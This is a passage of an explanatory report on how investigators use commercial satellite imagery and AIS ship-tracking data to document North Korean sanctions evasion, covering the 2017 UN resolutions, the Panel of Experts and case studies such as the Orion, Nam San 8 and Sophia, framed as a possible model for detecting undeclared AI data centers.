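# Commercial satellite imagery and ship tracking in North Korea sanctions investigations, and whether similar methods could find undeclared data centers

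## What the sanctions forbid and who investigated breaches

Commercial satellite images and ship-tracking data have been among the main evidence in investigations of North Korean sanctions evasion since 2017. The United Nations Security Council limits how much refined oil North Korea may import and forbids it to export coal. Much of the trade that breaks these rules goes by sea, and some of it passes from one ship to another without a port call. The experts who investigated this trade for the United Nations had no right to board the ships, so they worked from satellite images, the radio signals ships send to report their positions, shipping records, and information that governments chose to give them.

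An international agreement that required states to report their large data centers, the buildings full of computers used to train and run AI systems, would face a similar problem. A state might build one without reporting it, and the other parties would want to know whether they could find it from outside. How much the North Korean experience helps with that depends on what the evidence there could prove, which depends in turn on the rules investigators were trying to enforce.

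### The rules of 2017

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the UN Security Council passed resolution 1718, its first sanctions resolution against the country. By December 2017 it had passed ten, in response to six nuclear tests and repeated missile launches, according to *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments. All ten bind every UN member state, which must stop its nationals, its companies and the ships that fly its flag from trading in the forbidden goods. Three of the resolutions, all from 2017, contain the rules on coal and oil that matter here.

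The earliest is resolution 2371, in which the Council banned all North Korean exports of coal, iron and iron ore and empowered its sanctions committee to name individual ships, which are then barred from every port. The committee's web page, the UN Security Council's *Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)*, summarizes these measures. The later resolutions kept one exception, which lets Russian coal pass through the North Korean port of Rajin on its way to other countries. A ship that loads coal at Rajin may therefore be doing nothing wrong, so an investigator has to find out where the coal was mined as well as where it was loaded.

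The second resolution followed on 11 September 2017, after another nuclear test, and dealt with ship-to-ship transfers, in which one vessel passes its cargo to another on the water. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017) requires every state to forbid its nationals, companies and ships to take part in or facilitate such a transfer with a North Korean-flagged vessel, whatever the goods. A single transfer of any size is a breach. To prove one, an investigator has to show that two ships met, that cargo moved between them, and that one of them was North Korean. The last point can be difficult to prove because North Korean tankers have been physically disguised and have sailed under false names.

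Resolution 2375 also set the first limit on refined petroleum, which includes diesel and kerosene, at 500,000 barrels for the last three months of 2017 and 2 million barrels a year from January 2018. The 2-million-barrel limit never took effect. North Korea launched another ballistic missile on 28 November, and on 22 December the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2397* (2017), which set the refined petroleum cap at 500,000 barrels a year from 1 January 2018. One illegal transfer that UN investigators documented in 2018 came to more than 57,000 barrels, over a tenth of a year's allowance.

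In form the cap is a total ban with an exemption. The UN Security Council first prohibited all supply of refined petroleum to North Korea, direct or indirect, and then exempted deliveries up to the limit on three conditions:

- The supplying state notifies the Council's sanctions committee every thirty days of the amount supplied and of all the parties to the transaction.
- Nobody connected with North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes, or with sanctions evasion, takes part.
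- The fuel serves only the livelihood of North Korean civilians and earns no money for the weapons programmes.

The committee's secretary must warn all states when deliveries reach 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the limit. At 95 per cent, they must stop deliveries for the rest of the year. The committee publishes the running total on its website, by month and source country.

A direct delivery, in which a foreign tanker unloads at a North Korean port with no transfer at sea, can be legal. It becomes a violation if the supplying state fails to report it, if it breaks one of the other conditions, or if the annual cap has already been reached. Proving a breach of the cap is harder than proving an illegal transfer at sea, because investigators must add up many deliveries, most of them unreported. The Council told the committee to update its website as notifications came in, but the resolution set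 no procedure for adding unreported deliveries to the official total. This led to a dispute within months, when the United States told the committee that North Korea had already passed the cap and Russia replied that the reported figures did not show this.

Crude oil has a separate and larger allowance of 4 million barrels a year, with reports every ninety days.

### What a state may do with a suspect ship

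What a state can do with evidence from satellites and tracking signals depends on where the ship is. Resolution 2397 says a state must seize, inspect and impound a ship in one of its ports if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the ship took part in a prohibited activity. On the same grounds, the state may do this to a ship under its jurisdiction in its territorial waters, the belt of sea along its coast. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than proof, and each state judges for itself whether the evidence meets it. Once a ship has been impounded for six months, the flag state, where the ship is registered, can ask the committee to agree to its release on a promise of good conduct.

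On the high seas the powers are much weaker. Resolution 2375 calls on states to inspect suspect ships there, but only with the flag state's consent and only from warships or other marked government vessels. A flag state that refuses must order the ship to a convenient port for inspection. If it also refuses to do that, the state that sought the inspection reports the matter, and the committee considers putting the ship on the sanctions list. If the ship is listed, the flag state has to strike it from its register. This process takes longer than the one night a tanker needs to unload into another, and many of the transfers took place in international waters.

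Resolution 2397 also requires states to deregister any vessel that they reasonably believe was involved in a breach, and to stop their companies insuring it. States must respond promptly when another state asks for shipping information about a suspect cargo. Some ships switch off the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcast that gives their identity and position. The UN Security Council only expressed concern about this practice and asked for "enhanced vigilance".

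### The Committee and the Panel

The 1718 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution and made up of the Security Council's own members, oversees the sanctions. It examines alleged violations, grants exemptions and designates people, companies and ships for sanctions. In 2018 it designated thirty ships, twenty-seven of them on a single day in March, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018). States' cooperation with the Committee was patchy. All 193 UN members had ninety days to report how they were implementing resolution 2375, but the Committee had received only 83 reports by the end of 2018.

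The Committee decides by consensus. Its chair can circulate a proposal in writing, which passes if no member objects within five working days, but any member can place a hold on it, normally for up to six months. Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, describes the procedure in its *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee*. A member government can therefore block a designation it dislikes without refuting the evidence for it.

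A separate group, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea (the Panel), investigated breaches. The UN Security Council created it in *Resolution 1874* (2009), after North Korea's second nuclear test, with up to seven experts "acting under the direction of the Committee". A 2013 resolution added an eighth. The Secretary-General appointed the experts in consultation with the Committee, and the Council had to renew their mandate every year. The eight he named in April 2018 covered eight fields, from missiles to finance, only one of which was maritime transport.

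The Panel gathered and analysed information on breaches, wrote two reports a year and recommended action. It could not designate a ship, fine a company or order anyone to answer a question. When the Council created the Panel, it only urged states to supply information. The Panel's experts could visit a country and inspect seized goods if the government invited them, according to the UN Security Council's page on the mandate, but nothing in the mandate allowed them to board a ship at sea or enter a port on their own authority. They therefore wrote letters, 387 of them in 2018, and travelled to seventeen countries, including China and Russia but not North Korea. They could board a ship that a cooperative government had already impounded, and they inspected several vessels from the coal trade this way.

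The UN Panel of Experts got much of its raw material from governments. The *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), which is the Panel's annual report, credits Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States with reports on ship-to-ship transfers, alongside the Panel's own investigations. Some of its photographs are credited only to "Member State". In one case from October 2018, an unnamed government reported a suspected transfer between two tankers, and the Panel then used commercial tracking data to show that one of them was broadcasting another ship's identity. The sighting came from a state with its own interests, but the experts who checked it answered to the whole Committee, and readers of the published report can follow their checks much more easily than the sighting itself.

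The Panel sent its reports to the Committee first. It delivered this one on 1 February 2019, the Committee discussed it on 21 February, and the Council published it on 5 March. Governments described in a report as lax or complicit could therefore read it weeks before the public did. The Panel also complained of continuing cyberattacks and of leaks from its internal work.

Its independence mattered in the dispute over the cap. The Panel did not endorse the American claim that North Korea had exceeded the limit by the summer of 2018. It wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" for this, but reported that illegal transfers were becoming more frequent.

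### After the veto

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution to extend the Panel's mandate for another year, and the mandate expired on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)*. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team maintains that Russia wanted to avoid scrutiny, because North Korea had been shipping it arms since the autumn of 2023 and the Panel had begun to investigate. The team's eleven member governments oppose Russia on this matter, so their account calls for some caution, but the timing is consistent with it. The Panel's final report, which covered those arms shipments at length, appeared three weeks before the veto. Russia and China have argued that the Council should ease the sanctions because of their effect on the North Korean population.

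The veto ended only the Panel, which had investigated breaches for the Committee. The three resolutions of 2017 remain in force, and a UN official told the Council on 7 May 2025 that the Committee "continues to oversee the sanctions regime" (UN Security Council, *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2025).

Eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the Panel's work: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By May 2026 it had published two reports, one on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and one on North Korean cybercrime and IT workers. It has no mandate from the Council, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Its first report relies mainly on information from participating states, international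 organizations and civil society groups, and attributes many claims to "an MSMT participating state" without naming the state. The Panel also relied on unnamed governments, but it had to defend its text before a Committee that included states it accused. The eleven states sent their first report to the Council with a covering letter that encouraged the Committee to consider it (UN Security Council, 2025).

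Private investigators now do part of this work. The best known is the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit that uses publicly accessible information. Outsiders can compare its figures with those of governments. One member of the monitoring team put North Korean ammunition shipments to Russia at up to 9 million rounds in 2024 alone, while the Centre estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for the longer period from August 2023 to March 2025, though the two counts may not cover quite the same munitions. Conflict Armament Research, another British group, has examined the wreckage of North Korean missiles in Ukraine. Journalists also contribute, partly by publishing findings that would otherwise have stayed inside the Committee. For example, Reuters revealed that three of the Panel's experts had gone to Ukraine in the Panel's last month and traced a missile that had hit Kharkiv to North Korea.

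On 30 April 2026, exactly two years after the mandate ran out, the Council held an open briefing on North Korea. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, said the country's weapons programmes remained "a matter of serious concern" (UN Geneva, 2026). The other speaker was James Byrne, head of the Open Source Centre.

At the start of May 2026 the Committee had no chair, because Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's subsidiary bodies that year, and it had no panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's May forecast, *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026). Some Council members want the Panel back, and others seem to feel that the eleven-state team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate. The Committee can still receive evidence, but its divided members have to act on it. On 5 December 2025 the United States asked the Committee to list seven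 ships for violating the sanctions. China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until mid-June 2026, according to Security Council Report's February forecast, *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026). That is about the six months that the Committee's guidelines normally allow.

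## What ship-tracking signals and satellite images can show

An AIS signal gives a ship's name and path, but both depend on the crew's honesty. A satellite image doesn't depend on the crew, but it shows the ship at only one moment and without its name, so much of an investigator's work is matching images to signals.

### What a ship broadcasts

AIS began as a way for ships to avoid collisions. A ship's transponder automatically broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio to receivers on nearby ships and on shore. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, requires AIS on all passenger ships, on all ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, and on cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic ones (gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume). A tanker 100 metres long is well above both limits. The crew must keep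 the transponder on at all times, except where international agreements protect navigational information. IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) restates these duties. Its amendments, which should take effect on 1 January 2028, also let ships use a newer system, the VHF Data Exchange System, in place of AIS.

The contents of the messages come from three places:

- The ship's instruments supply position, course and speed. The position normally comes from a satellite-navigation receiver such as GPS.
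- An installer programs the ship's identity numbers, name, type and dimensions into the set.
- The crew types in the destination, the expected time of arrival and the draught, which is the depth of the hull below the waterline.

A loaded tanker sits deeper than an empty one, so accurate draught readings before and after a meeting at sea would show whether cargo had moved. But draught is one of the least reliable fields in a ship's tracking signal. In February 2026 all 27 EU governments, the European Commission and several shipping bodies proposed replacing free typing with fixed formats, in IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026). They noted that most ships do not specify the units for their draught. Of 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam, only 37 per cent had entered the port's standard code as their destination, and the rest had used more than thirty other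 versions. Ships bound for Rotterdam rarely have a reason to hide it, so a garbled destination is weak evidence of deception.

*Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part I* (Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues, 2020) gives the interval between a ship's AIS messages as 2 to 10 seconds, depending on the type of ship. A ship at anchor transmits about once every three minutes. Analysts receive fewer messages than ships send. *DAS-AIS Association Patterns for Vessel Monitoring on an Operational Subsea Fibre Link* (2026) uses a week of AIS data collected from 687 vessels near an undersea cable. The typical vessel's messages were about 70 seconds apart, and about 91 per cent of vessels had a median interval of three minutes or less. A ship at 10 knots covers about 360 metres in 70 seconds, so where reception is good an analyst can place it to within a few hundred metres at any moment.

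### The MMSI and the IMO number

An AIS set sends two identity numbers. One is the MMSI, a nine-digit radio identity. Its first three digits show which country's administration is responsible for the ship, so an MMSI that begins with 667 belongs to Sierra Leone. The current rules are in *Assignment and use of identities in the maritime mobile service* (2026), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio. A ship that changes flag needs a new MMSI (ITU, 2003), and its old number may pass to another vessel. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) warned that MMSIs are therefore not unique and that one number can appear in two places at once. A track that follows one MMSI over several years may start with one ship and end with another.

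The IMO number has seven digits and is meant to stay with the hull for life, through every change of name, flag and owner, so the Panel's reports give it after almost every ship's name. IMO introduced the scheme in 1987 to make fraud harder, and a private company, S&P Global Market Intelligence, issues the numbers. Owners must also mark the number permanently on the hull or superstructure, but only passenger ships have to carry it on a horizontal surface visible from the air, so an analyst looking straight down at a tanker cannot expect to read it. The number in the AIS message is not a reliable substitute because it is only an entry in the set's memory. The tanker Yuk Tung broadcast one that belonged to a ship off West Africa.

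### How the signal travels, and why it stops

AIS uses very high frequency radio, which travels roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. According to Soldi and colleagues, a ship can typically receive another ship's signal from up to 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) away, and a shore station from up to 40. Farther out, only satellites can pick up the signal. The system's designers did not plan for satellite reception, but AIS receivers have worked in orbit since 2008. From an altitude of 600 kilometres, the horizon is 1,440 nautical miles away.

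A satellite's wide view makes it harder to pick out individual ships' messages in crowded waters. Ships near one another avoid transmitting at the same instant by using time slots that their neighbours leave free. Each of the two channels has about 2,200 slots a minute, according to *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023). A ship that reports every ten seconds needs six slots a minute, so about 730 such ships would fill both channels. The sharing works only among ships within about 50 nautical miles of each other. A satellite receives many such groups together, and messages from different groups collide. Soldi and colleagues report that early receivers in orbit performed poorly over central Europe, the Gulf of Mexico and South-East Asia for this reason. A ship needs only one message to get through to appear on the map, and an early Norwegian analysis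 put the chance of detection close to 100 per cent with 1,000 vessels in view, but the seas around China, Korea and Japan often hold far more vessels than that.

Satellites also pass out of range of ships, which leaves gaps in tracking. Soldi and colleagues report gaps of up to nine hours near the Equator for receivers on Earth-observation satellites, and shorter gaps at higher latitudes such as Korea's. Larger satellite fleets have since shortened these gaps.

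Gaps in the data close to shore have different causes. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) found that coverage from land receivers faded towards the mouth of the bay, so the first or last contact with a ship was often deep inside it. Crews may also switch off their transponders while moored, although the rules forbid it. When a ship vanished from the data and returned, the researchers could not easily tell whether it had gone to sea or stayed at its berth.

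The best-developed method for identifying ships that deliberately stop transmitting comes from fisheries research. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) examined 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019, and *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* describes the same method step by step. Analysts discard gaps in waters where satellites receive fewer than ten positions a day, and gaps that start or end within 50 nautical miles of the coast, where tracking passes from shore stations to satellites. From the remaining gaps, they keep those that are hard to explain given how often the ship was transmitting and how good reception was, using thresholds tested against a separate set of known cases. The 2022 study found more than 55,000 suspected cases, involving more than 40 per cent of the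 fishing vessels in the waters it covered. Many were probably innocent, since crews also go silent to hide good fishing grounds from competitors or to avoid pirates.

Applied to North Korea, these rules would discard many of the most important AIS gaps, because tankers unload in port and often wait in coastal anchorages, well inside the 50-mile strip. Investigators there have to rely on context, such as whether other ships nearby stayed visible during the gap and whether the area is known for interference or bad weather, which *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* names as sources of confusion. They can also consider how long the gap lasted. The UN Panel of Experts (2020) found that the Sen Lin 01, a tanker then sailing under the flag of Sierra Leone, sent no AIS signal on record for over ten months, from December 2018 to October 2019. Between January and July 2019 it called at the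 North Korean port of Nampo at least fifteen times. Poor reception cannot plausibly explain so long a gap from a ship that kept making the same voyage. Evidence of the port calls had to come from sources other than AIS, and one government supplied an image of the ship at Nampo on 20 August 2019.

### Optical and radar images

An optical satellite records reflected sunlight, producing an image that looks like a photograph from above. The image's resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* counts anything better than one metre as high resolution and lists buildings, roads and vehicles among the features visible at that level. Optical images are the easiest to interpret and the only ones that show colour, but they are useless at night and blocked by cloud.

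A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works in darkness and through cloud. A steel hull has many corners that throw the pulse straight back, while calm water reflects most of it away, so a ship appears as a bright mark on a dark sea. Software finds ships by comparing each small patch of the image with the water around it and marking patches that are brighter by more than a set margin. Soldi and colleagues describe this technique as mature, though it performs worse when the software models the state of the sea badly, and speckle, the grainy texture of radar images, can confuse it. Radar shows a ship's outline and brightest fittings but not its paint, so it is much better for detecting a ship than for identifying it.

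Optical and radar satellites are both limited by revisit time, the time between passes over the same place. A satellite in low orbit images a strip tens to hundreds of kilometres wide, and satellites with very fine pixels generally cover narrower strips. Soldi and colleagues note that a group of at least four radar satellites in polar orbit, such as Italy's COSMO-SkyMed, can view a place on the Equator at least twice a day. Suppose that two tankers lie alongside each other for six hours and that satellite passes come twelve hours apart. If the meeting is equally likely to start at any time, there is a 50% chance that a satellite passes over during it. With one optical pass a day, the chance falls to 25%, and cloud reduces it further. The UN Panel of Experts also listed night transfers among the methods of evasion, so the real chance for an optical satellite is lower still.

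### A 100-metre tanker at three pixel sizes

A small tanker of the kind that can supply North Korea might be 100 metres long and about 16 metres wide. The number of pixels it fills depends on the satellite.

| Pixel size | Pixels along the hull | Pixels across the hull | Pixels in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 | 1 to 2 | about 16 |
| 3 m | 33 | about 5 | about 180 |
| 0.5 m | 200 | 32 | about 6,400 |

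In an image with 10-metre pixels, a 100-metre tanker is a short bright streak. An analyst can tell that a ship is present, which way it points and roughly how long it is, but an error of about one pixel at each end means the length could be between 80 and 120 metres. A small tanker, a coal carrier and a container feeder of that size look much the same. If the ship is moving, its wake may be easier to see than its hull. Two tankers side by side make a streak about three pixels wide, which could also be one larger ship.

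In a satellite image with 3-metre resolution, the shape of a ship's hull is visible, and an analyst can measure its length to within about 6 metres. The deckhouse, the block of cabins topped by the bridge, stands out at the stern, and two ships lying side by side usually appear as two hulls. On a bulk carrier, the type of ship that carries coal, the largest hatches may show as a row of blocks. Pipes, cranes and other fittings mostly blur into the deck.

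At half-metre resolution, an analyst can normally tell a tanker from a bulk carrier easily. A bulk carrier has a line of large rectangular hatch covers, often with cranes between them. A tanker has no large hatches, and pipes run along the middle of its deck to a cluster of valves amidships, where the crew connects the hoses. The funnel, the lifeboats and the big rubber fenders that keep two hulls apart are all several pixels across. The hoses are usually thinner than a pixel and hard to see. The ship's painted name is unreadable because the letters are small and lie on the vertical sides of the hull.

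### Matching a hull

To identify a ship in an image, analysts compare it with earlier pictures of the ship they suspect it is, such as a port photograph or a dated satellite image from a time when the ship was transmitting accurate tracking signals. They measure length and width first, then compare the number and spacing of the hatches, the distance from the stern to the valves, the position of the funnel and cranes, and any oddity such as a patched deck. The colour of the deck and hull helps, but light changes how paint looks and crews can repaint a ship in a few days.

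A ship's layout is much better for ruling ships out than for confirming a match. If the suspect ship has four hatches, a bulk carrier with five is a different ship, even if everything else matches. Two ships that match on every point may still be sister ships, since shipyards often build small tankers in series from the same drawings. Analysts can then identify the ship only if they can exclude its sisters, for instance by showing that each was elsewhere that day, or if the hull has a mark that the others lack.

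A ship's wake shows its direction of travel, which an analyst can check against the course in the AIS message. A ship with no wake is stopped or nearly so, as ships usually are during a transfer. In radar images, a moving ship often appears beside its wake instead of at the head of it, because motion towards or away from the satellite shifts its apparent position parallel to the satellite's path. At 10 knots the shift can reach several hundred metres. Analysts can use it to estimate the ship's speed, and they have to correct for it before comparing the ship's position with an AIS track.

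### Joining an image to a track

Analysts can match ships in a satellite image to AIS signals because the exact time of the image is known. They take each nearby ship's last AIS position before that time and its first one after, estimate where the ship was when the image was taken, and mark the point on the image. The estimate is less accurate when the two messages are further apart. If they are three minutes apart, a ship at 10 knots moves about 900 metres between them. That is fine on the open sea but makes matching difficult in an anchorage, where several ships may lie within that distance. *DAS-AIS Association Patterns for Vessel Monitoring on an Operational Subsea Fibre Link* reports the same difficulty in identifying which ship had crossed a cable, and concludes that AIS is "cooperative contextual evidence rather than exact ground truth".

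Once the points are on the image, several things can happen:

- A hull lies where the track puts it, with the right length and heading. The signal is probably honest, at least about position.
- A hull lies where the track puts it, but its size or type is wrong for the ship named in the message. The position is probably true and the identity probably false.
- A hull has no track. Either it is too small to need a set, or its crew has switched the set off, or nobody received the signal.
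- A track has no hull. If the sky was clear and the timing is right, the broadcast position is false.

Windward, whose ship-tracking platform the Panel used, describes two cases from the Panel's September 2023 report. In the first, ships connected with the oil trade to North Korea had disappeared from AIS in Sansha Bay, in China's Fujian province. Satellite images showed them anchored where analysts had assumed they were, but not what they were doing there. In the second, from April 2023, the tanker New Konk's AIS signal showed a voyage in the Taiwan Strait, while a satellite image showed what Windward calls a "candidate vessel" in North Korea's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

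"Candidate" is the right word because the image could establish only that a ship of the right appearance was off North Korea. Identifying it as the New Konk depended on the hull match, and sister ships can look alike. An image showing empty water at the broadcast position in the strait, taken at the time of the broadcast, would have been a stronger test of the signal, because it would have proved the position false without anyone having to recognize a ship. It would not have shown where the New Konk was, so a complete case needs both images. Windward sells the service it is describing, which is a reason to prefer the Panel's more cautious wording where the two differ.

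### Twelve hours of silence

Suppose a tanker stops transmitting for twelve hours. At 10 knots, it can travel 120 nautical miles in that time. If nothing is known about where it went, it may be anywhere in a circle of that radius, which covers about 155,000 square kilometres of open sea, about one and a half times the area of South Korea.

Knowing where a tanker's signal resumes narrows the area it could have visited. At 10 knots, a tanker that reappears after 12 hours where it vanished can have gone no more than 60 nautical miles out, which reduces the circle of possible positions to a quarter of its size, about 39,000 square kilometres. If it reappears 80 nautical miles away, the possible positions form an ellipse of about 29,000 square kilometres around the two points. Time spent on a transfer narrows the area further. If the tanker spent six of the 12 hours alongside another ship and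 then returned to its starting point, it had only six hours to sail, so the meeting took place within 30 nautical miles, in an area of under 10,000 square kilometres. All these figures depend on the assumed speed, and at 12 knots instead of 10, each circle grows by 44 per cent.

Even the smaller areas are expensive to search. Commercial optical images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, one set of images of the full circle would cost about $2.3 million and show only one moment of the twelve hours. Ordering images two hours into the gap would cut the search area to about 4,300 square kilometres, but gaps that short are too common to justify an order. By the time a gap looks suspicious, the analyst usually has to rely on existing images, and satellite operators photograph coasts far more regularly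 than open water.

For these reasons, investigators watch the places where smugglers have to go. A tanker can meet another ship almost anywhere, but it can unload a full cargo only where there are pipes, storage tanks, and jetties or mooring buoys. The UN Panel of Experts identified the Marine Import Terminal at Nampo as the main port to which foreign tankers delivered refined oil. One government assessed that Nampo had equipment for unloading tankers, large storage facilities and rail lines to carry the fuel inland. A square 10 kilometres on each side is enough to cover such a terminal and its approaches, and an image of it would cost $1,500 at the same cheapest rate. Daily images will usually show a tanker that stays for a day or more, and radar can replace them on cloudy days.

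Regular images of an anchorage show which ships come and go, whether or not they are transmitting. An analyst can note a ship's layout there and look for the same layout at Nampo a week later. Images of the two places don't show where the oil came from. A tanker photographed at a North Korean jetty is at the end of its voyage, so to find the ship that supplied it, investigators have to work backwards through older images and the tracks of every vessel that could have met it on the way.

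## From a sighting to a finding

To show that a tanker broke the sanctions, an investigator has to establish six things: which ship it was, that it was at the place in question, that it loaded or transferred something there, what the cargo was, where the cargo came from, and who was responsible. An investigator can be wrong about any one of these and right about the rest, and the evidence for each can have its own innocent explanations.

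| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Which ship it was | A close photograph of the name or IMO number; a hull match in a satellite image | A sister ship, or a ship that has taken over an old name or radio number |
| It was at the place | An AIS position and a dated image that agree; a sighting by a patrol ship or aircraft | A faulty transponder, or a bad estimate of position between two signals |
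| It loaded or transferred something | Hoses, working cranes, shrinking piles on the quay, a hull that sits lower on leaving | The ship was waiting, sheltering, under repair or unloading |
| What the cargo was | The look of the piles; samples; cargo papers | A lawful cargo |
| Where the cargo came from | The loading port; earlier voyages; certificates of origin | Russian coal in transit through Rajin |
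| Who was responsible | Registers of ships and companies; hire contracts; insurance; payments | The owner had sold the ship, or had hired it out and knew nothing of the voyage |

An investigator who is 90 per cent sure of each of the six claims, and whose doubts are unrelated, is only about 53 per cent sure that all six are true. But few of the rules require all six. The ban on ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels covers any goods, so the first three claims are enough if one of the ships is North Korean. Showing a breach of the coal ban requires the first five. Showing a breach of the refined petroleum cap also requires a quantity, and any action against an owner or manager requires the sixth claim.

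### Five ships in North Korean ports

James Byrne of the Open Source Centre presented evidence on five cargo ships to the UN Security Council on 30 April 2026. The evidence was strongest for the Orion, a 130-metre Russian-flagged vessel. The ship left Sakhalin, in Russia's Far East, on 6 April, and its transponder broadcast from the North Korean port of Songnim on 16, 18 and 20 April. The Centre collected images from three companies, whose satellites carry different kinds of sensor, and found the ship at the position it had broadcast.

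An image from 19 April shows the Orion's hatches open and coal going into the hold. Other images show trucks and excavators moving coal to conveyor belts while the piles on the quay shrink. The shrinking piles matter because open hatches beside a heap of coal could also mean the ship was unloading. The exemption for Russian coal covers only Rajin, so coal leaving Songnim for abroad has no lawful explanation. Byrne did not tell the Council who owned the Orion or where it took the coal.

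In March 2026 the crew of the Peaceful 8 tried to hide the ship's location by broadcasting a false voyage to the Russian Far East. A satellite image of the broadcast position shows empty sea, and images from the same day show the ship at Wonsan, on North Korea's east coast, with coal being loaded into its open hold. The New Konk case lacked such a pair of images.

The evidence for the other three ships was uneven. The Centre's images show the Fu Run Da 1 at the Nampo coal terminal and then leaving with coal visible in its hold, which confirms that it had loaded. They show the Ostrov Antsiferova at Chongjin on three visits, with its hold open beside piles of material. The Dream Wave appears at anchor off Tanchon and then sailing into the port towards coal stored on the pier. Byrne concluded that all five ships had loaded banned goods, but the images of the Dream Wave that he described do not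 show it loading. He also said that the Centre had left out other ships that it thought had probably made similar visits. The American representative called the evidence "irrefutable", but it was stronger for the Orion than for the Dream Wave.

### One tanker at two dates

In March 2018, the 1718 Committee put the North Korean tanker Nam San 8 on its sanctions list, barring it from every port. Around midnight on 31 July that year, a Japanese navy supply ship found it on the high seas about 400 kilometres south-southeast of Shanghai, lying alongside another vessel with hoses connected between them. Japan's Ministry of Defense reported the sighting in *Suspicion of illegal ship-to-ship transfers of goods by NAM SAN 8* (2018), which includes photographs taken at half past midnight and one of the tanker from the morning of 30 July.

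The crew of a ship close enough to take these photographs knew their own position and could identify the tanker far more reliably than analysts could from satellite images. Crews have little reason to connect hoses except to pump liquid, though a photograph cannot show whether the pumps were running or which way the liquid was moving. The transfer would be illegal even if the liquid was fresh water or fuel for the tanker's own engines, because the ban covers all goods. The sighting is therefore nearly complete evidence of an illegal ship-to-ship transfer.

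The same photographs prove very little about the refined petroleum cap, because they don't show what the liquid was, how much of it there was or where it came from. The second ship also had no name. It flew a flag that looked Chinese, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a separate photograph of it, but without the ship's identity investigators had no owner or insurer to question. Japan notified the 1718 Committee and raised the matter with China, but said only that it "strongly suspects" an illegal transfer.

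Japan had used the same phrase, "strongly suspects", five months earlier for weaker evidence. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2018) reported in February that a patrol aircraft had found another North Korean tanker, the Chon Ma San, beside the Maldivian-flagged Xin Yuan 18 at midnight with their lights on. The ministry did not mention hoses. Two ships can lie together to move a sick sailor or look at a broken engine, so the third claim was much less secure than in the Nam San 8 case. But both ships were identified, and investigators could ask the Maldives about the Xin Yuan 18. Readers who saw only the phrase would not know how different the two cases were.

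The Nam San 8 was seen again in December 2019, about 290 kilometres southeast of Shanghai, with hoses connected to a small ship of unknown nationality. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2019) thought this might be the same small ship its forces had photographed beside the Nam San 1 the day before. Repeated meetings like these make an innocent explanation less likely, even though no single photograph shows the cargo.

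VOA, the American government-funded broadcaster, reported that the public ship-tracking website MarineTraffic placed the Nam San 8 near the island of Xiaoqu Shan, in the Ningbo-Zhoushan area of eastern China, on 24 October 2026. The position proves that a transponder using the tanker's identity sent a signal giving that location. The tanker was probably there, since a crew has little to gain by posing as a ship on the sanctions list. But nobody reported a second vessel, a hose or a satellite image of a ship-to-ship transfer. The Nam San 8 may have been waiting for orders, sheltering or passing through.

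Neil Watts, a former member of the UN Panel of Experts, told VOA that the area was "synonymous with illicit ship-to-ship transfers" and that such transfers let listed ships work around the port ban. That history is a good reason to order satellite images of the area, but it doesn't show what one tanker did there in October. Ham, a reporter for VOA's Korean service, later counted twelve North Korean tankers, four of them on the UN list, that had sent signals from the high seas or Chinese waters within a week. He wrote that nobody had confirmed whether the movements were official trade or smuggling, and North Korea is allowed to import some fuel.

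The later observation, though weaker, may be easier to act on. In 2018 the Nam San 8 was on the high seas, where another state needed North Korea's consent to board it. In 2026, according to Watts, it had spent time in territorial waters among the Chinese islands, where China may inspect and impound a ship under its jurisdiction if it has reasonable grounds. The earlier photographs could help supply those grounds. VOA asked the Chinese government about the tankers and got no answer.

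### The Sophia becomes the Prada

The case of the bulk carrier Sophia began with satellite images that showed it loading coal at Nampo in September and December 2024, and ended with the ship's detention. It was built in 2008 and can carry 17,400 tonnes. Shim's *South Korea detains Tanzania-flagged ship over North sanctions* and PortNews' *South Korea confirms four-month detention of Tanzania-flagged bulker Prada* (2026) report that it sailed as the Hua Tai Shan under the Chinese flag until 2020, was renamed the Sophia in 2024 and later became the Prada.

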